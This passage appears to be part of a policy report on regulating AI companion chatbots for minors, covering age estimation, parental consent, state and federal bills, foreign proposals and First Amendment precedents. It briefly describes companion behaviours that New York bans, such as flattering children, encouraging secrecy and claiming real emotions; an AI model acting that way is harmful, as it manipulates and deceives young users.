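Ambrose objects that a service must check everybody to find its minors. If the state attorneys general are right that minors hold 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, asking every account holder for an ID would mean collecting documents from nine adults for each minor found.

Estimating age from behavior first reduces the number of documents. Suppose that the system misses 12% of minors, as OpenAI's reportedly did, and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would then flag

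0.88 × 2.1 million ≈ 1.85 million minors

0.05 × 18.9 million ≈ 0.95 million adults

About a third of the people flagged would be adults, who would have to either send a selfie or document, or accept the restrictions. The other 18 million adults would send nothing, but the company would still have analyzed their activity to estimate their ages, and some of them use a companion to discuss things they have told nobody else.

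Companies can limit the data they keep by having an outside firm check ages. OpenAI uses Persona, which it says deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. The Australian trial's evaluators also favored keeping the checker separate from the service. But they found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had verified their age, although nobody had required this. Outside firms can also be hacked. In October 2025 Discord said hackers who broke into one of its contractors might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which people had sent in to dispute decisions about their age.

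Parental consent adds another sensitive record, because it connects a named adult to a particular child and that child's companion. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI's records. If the company had collected parental consent, those records could have included parents' names and proof of identity. A safer system would leave the identity check to the phone's family account or a separate firm. The companion company would receive only a code confirming that a parent had agreed, and the parent could later cancel it.

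## What lawmakers have chosen and what courts allow

American legislators have mostly avoided the problem of identifying a parent by passing chatbot laws that put duties on companies instead of requiring parental consent. In August 2026, JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states that year, and 16 of those bills had become law. By November there were nearly 126 bills in 37 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

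A presidential order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors as a result.

### Consent laws

Legislators in Florida, Missouri and Vermont considered parental consent or monitoring for chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Few states, if any, appear to have enacted a consent rule specifically for chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion laws passed by September 2026. It describes parents managing privacy settings and screen time, not deciding whether a child may have a companion at all.

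App store laws come closer to the council's rule. Loeb & Loeb (2026) explain that these laws require a store to verify a user's age category and get verifiable parental consent before a minor downloads an app. Because the requirement applies to calculators as well as Replika, a parent who gets a request for every app may approve a companion as quickly as a flashlight. A child can also avoid the request by using the companion's website. California chose a weaker version. Parents will enter a child's age when they set up a device, and apps will receive an age bracket, but The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* notes that parents don't have to approve downloads.

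Consent can also weaken a protection. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists two South Carolina proposals that failed in 2026. They would have protected minors from manipulative features but let a parent's consent override that protection. This is almost the opposite of what Brownell wanted when he warned against using consent to excuse companies.

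California's law on social media feeds shows how to prevent that. The law firm Orrick explains that under it, a parent's consent doesn't waive any claim against the company for harm to the child's mental health.

### Laws that come close to a ban

Connecticut has enacted a conditional ban that takes effect in 2027. A company may not offer an AI companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues say the list of these interactions is broader than in other states, and it includes offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions.

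The law gives parents no say, and which companions minors can use depends largely on how regulators read "capable of". A language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user pushes hard enough, so a strict reading could keep nearly every companion away from minors. On a looser reading, a company that tested its product well and fixed the problems it found could go on serving minors.

New York has come close to a ban by prohibiting features. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companions from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a companion may not flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child.

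Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) described the bill as an outright ban when the legislature passed it in June. That overstates the law's text, though it may only slightly overstate its effect. A Replika "friend" can hardly serve as one if it cannot claim feelings or friendship, although a homework helper with a cartoon face could comply fairly easily. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the law leaves several categories broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins.

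### Duties on companies

Most of the enacted laws leave companions open to minors and regulate how the company runs them. These three show the range:

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | New York, October 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Companion chatbots, but not many customer service bots, game characters or voice assistants | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots |
| For all users | Suicide and self-harm protocol; notice that it is AI if users might think otherwise | Notice that it is AI; crisis detection and referral | Set by an earlier state law |
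| For under-18s | Break reminders every three hours; no sexually explicit material | Additional protections | A dozen banned features |
| Enforcement | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | Private lawsuits, $1,000 per violation | State attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Several other states, including Oregon, modeled laws on California's SB 243, though JCOTS reports that many of the bill's early supporters withdrew their support after legislators changed it at the industry's request. Companies must file annual reports on crisis referrals from 2027, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Those reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how often users are in danger.

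SB 243's extra protections apply only when a company *knows* that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. In September 2026 California closed much of this gap with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must now either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors. The second option avoids the age checks that Ambrose objects to. A consent rule can't offer that option, because a company can't reasonably require parental consent for every adult user.

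Oregon's law has stricter requirements for crises. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), companies must interrupt a conversation with a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues explain that if the user continues after the referral, the chatbot must intervene further in a way based on clinical best practices. This could help users who ignore the first referral.

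JCOTS also prefers duties. Virginia's legislators sent it two chatbot bills to study instead of passing them, and it recommended trying again with rules for all chatbots, not only those sold as companions. Minors' accounts would start with the safest settings, and romantic or other intimate features would be off. Parents could then loosen the settings to suit the child. If a parent did nothing, the protections would stay in place, as in ChatGPT for Teens.

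### Two bills in Congress

The US Senate has one bill for parental consent and one for a ban. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues, two of them Democrats, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April (U.S. Senate, *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act is older, and he offered a version of it in committee (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026).

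| | CHATBOT Act, as introduced | GUARD Act, Hawley's committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Those whose main function is an AI chatbot, including general-purpose ones | Chatbots that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction |
| Under 13 | Only through a family account | No access |
| 13 to 17 | Only with verifiable parental consent | No access |
| Age checks | Not required | Required for every user of a companion |
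| Enforcement | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | US and state attorneys general, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation |
| Would take effect | One year after enactment | 180 days after enactment |

Under the CHATBOT Act, a company that knows a new user is 13 to 17 must notify a parent and get consent before the teenager can create an account. If the parent later withdraws consent, the company must disable the account. Existing accounts without consent would close too. The user or parent could ask for a copy of the data within 90 days.

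The bill also offers parents of teenagers a "family account", with controls over time, notifications and how much the chatbot remembers. If they consent but don't create one, the company has to lock the controls over time and notifications, among others, at their most protective setting. A father who wants to give his 17-year-old another half hour a day would therefore need a family account, which would also let him read a full record of the child's conversations. Even if he never reads it, a teenager who knows that he can may behave much as Patton predicted.

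The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, among the bill's supporters. The institute's own version of the consent approach is the custodial account, which in banking is an account that a child owns and an adult manages. The bill's family accounts are based on nearly the same idea.

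In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". That is a fair description of the requirement to ask for parental consent, which would apply to a 17-year-old with a job as well as to a 13-year-old. But the criticism is less fair about the outcome, because each family could still say yes or no, whereas the GUARD Act would not let any family say yes.

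The two bills also cover different products. The CHATBOT Act would require consent for ChatGPT, which the council's definition arguably leaves out. Because the act applies only to services whose main function is to provide a chatbot, it might not cover AI characters inside a social network such as Instagram. It would also do little about chatbots that people can use without an account.

The GUARD Act defines a companion partly by what happens in the conversation, including "emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT could meet that definition when a 15-year-old tells it about her day, depending on how it replies. Civil liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

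The council's majority supported parental consent for companions in particular, and neither bill does that or cites the vote. Hawley introduced his bill four months before the vote and Cruz introduced his two months after it, but timing alone is not evidence of influence.

The Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The Commerce Committee amended the CHATBOT Act, then approved it in August without recorded opposition. The committee's summary mentions reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. The original text contained neither provision.

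Neither bill appears to have reached a vote of the full Senate. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in mid-November that senators hoped to pass a child safety measure in the annual defense bill, but that measure concerns lawsuits over sexual exploitation. Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

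Congress is also considering several bills that impose duties. The House passed the KIDS Act in June, and its chatbot section requires disclosure, crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) says differences with the Senate's versions of some measures leave the act's future unclear. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which limits manipulative design. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed individuals' right to sue from the bill.

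Legislators can support more than one approach. John Curtis and Adam Schiff helped introduce the CHATBOT Act and also sponsor the SAFE KIDS Act, a bill about safety duties described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

### Proposals abroad

In a November 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called for something close to graduated access, with a minimum age of 16 across the European Union for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, and access from 13 if a parent agrees. The resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose the law that would put it into effect.

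China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require companies to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and to provide controls that let the guardian limit time and block particular characters. The council's rule is almost identical. Regulators can change a draft before adopting it, so these may not be the rules companies must follow now.

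The British proposal on simulated romance is closer to New York's approach. It would bar minors from that one feature but let them use the rest of the companion.

### What the Supreme Court has said

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, minors have much of the freedom of speech that adults have. The most important precedent for a consent rule is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned selling or renting violent video games to minors, though parents could still buy the games for them. The state argued that the ban helped parents, but the Supreme Court struck it down 7 to 2.

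Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that the state may block speech to minors until a parent approves. He wrote that such laws "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto" rather than enforce parents' authority. He also doubted that the state may punish companies for reaching children whose parents might disapprove.

The Court applied *strict scrutiny*, the hardest test for a law to pass. The state has to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. California relied on psychological studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court found that they mostly showed correlation and said the state bears the risk of uncertainty.

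That is nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle. Potenza thought uncertainty about companions justified a rule, but under strict scrutiny the same uncertainty would count against the rule. The research on companions is also largely correlational, so a state that had to meet the *Brown* standard today would probably struggle.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made some age restrictions easier to defend. Texas required age verification on websites where more than a third of the content was sexual material harmful to minors, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. States could already keep such material from minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the age checks therefore burdened adults' rights only incidentally, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

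*Paxton* concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see, and it didn't overrule *Brown*. It helps a state that wants to keep a companion's sexual features from minors, but it doesn't settle whether a state may restrict a 16-year-old's access to a companion that discusses schoolwork. Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress, therefore overstated the decision's effect when it said the ruling removed "a major legal obstacle" to the bills before the Commerce Committee.

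### Consent laws for social media

The closest tests so far are laws that require a parent's consent for a minor's social media account. By July 2026, 21 states had passed some kind of social media law for minors, according to Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Trial judges have often blocked the consent laws. Federal judges first blocked the Arkansas and Ohio laws, then permanently struck them down in 2025, in cases brought by NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. The judges relied heavily on *Brown*.

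Appeals courts have been more sympathetic to the states. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that a federal appeals court has since let Ohio enforce its law. In November 2025, another appeals court let Florida enforce a law that bars children under 14 from some platforms and requires parental consent for those aged 14 and 15.

The Supreme Court has intervened only provisionally. In August 2025 it refused to stop Mississippi from enforcing a consent law for all minors while NetChoice's challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but he agreed with the refusal because he thought NetChoice had not shown that waiting would do enough harm. The refusal did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

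### How the arguments apply to companions

No court seems to have decided whether a state may require parental consent for AI companions. JCOTS wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state chatbot laws on free speech grounds.

A state defending a consent rule could argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech, because no person chose the words or meant anything by them. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, and the case settled before a higher court could consider either point.

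The state's better argument is probably that it is regulating a business relationship. Unlike a video game, which is a finished work, a companion stores what a child tells it, adapts to her and continues for months, usually under a contract that most states already let a minor cancel. A rule about who may open such an account need not depend on any idea the companion expresses. The state could add that the rule is milder than a ban because parents can still consent.

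The companies and civil liberties groups have strong replies. Users write to a companion as well as read its answers, so a consent rule restricts what a teenager may say as well as what she may read. Adults would lose some anonymity if every user had to prove their age. The state also has alternatives that restrict less speech, such as crisis protocols and parental controls, which several states have already adopted. A parent's power to consent is a weaker defense than it seems, because parents could also buy the video games under the law struck down in *Brown*.

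The choice of which products to cover creates another legal problem for the state. A law that covers only companions has to distinguish them from other chatbots, and the obvious way is by the content of their responses. The GUARD Act does this with the phrase "suggesting affection or attachment". A court could treat that as regulating speech by its content, which usually triggers strict scrutiny. The CHATBOT Act looks more neutral because it covers nearly all chatbots regardless of what they say. But it would also require a 17-year-old to get a parent's consent for access to a very large amount of ordinary information, and that could fail even the less strict test for content-neutral laws.

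Laws that impose duties may face the same objection. A law requiring disclosure that a chatbot is AI compels a short factual statement, and courts often accept such requirements. New York's ban on telling a child that the chatbot has opinions is much closer to a rule about content.

A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring consent only for a companion's romantic and sexual features. *Paxton* would support at least the sexual part, and that is where many parents most want a say. But a 14-year-old could still sign up, without asking a parent, for a companion that lacks those features and spend every night confiding in it.
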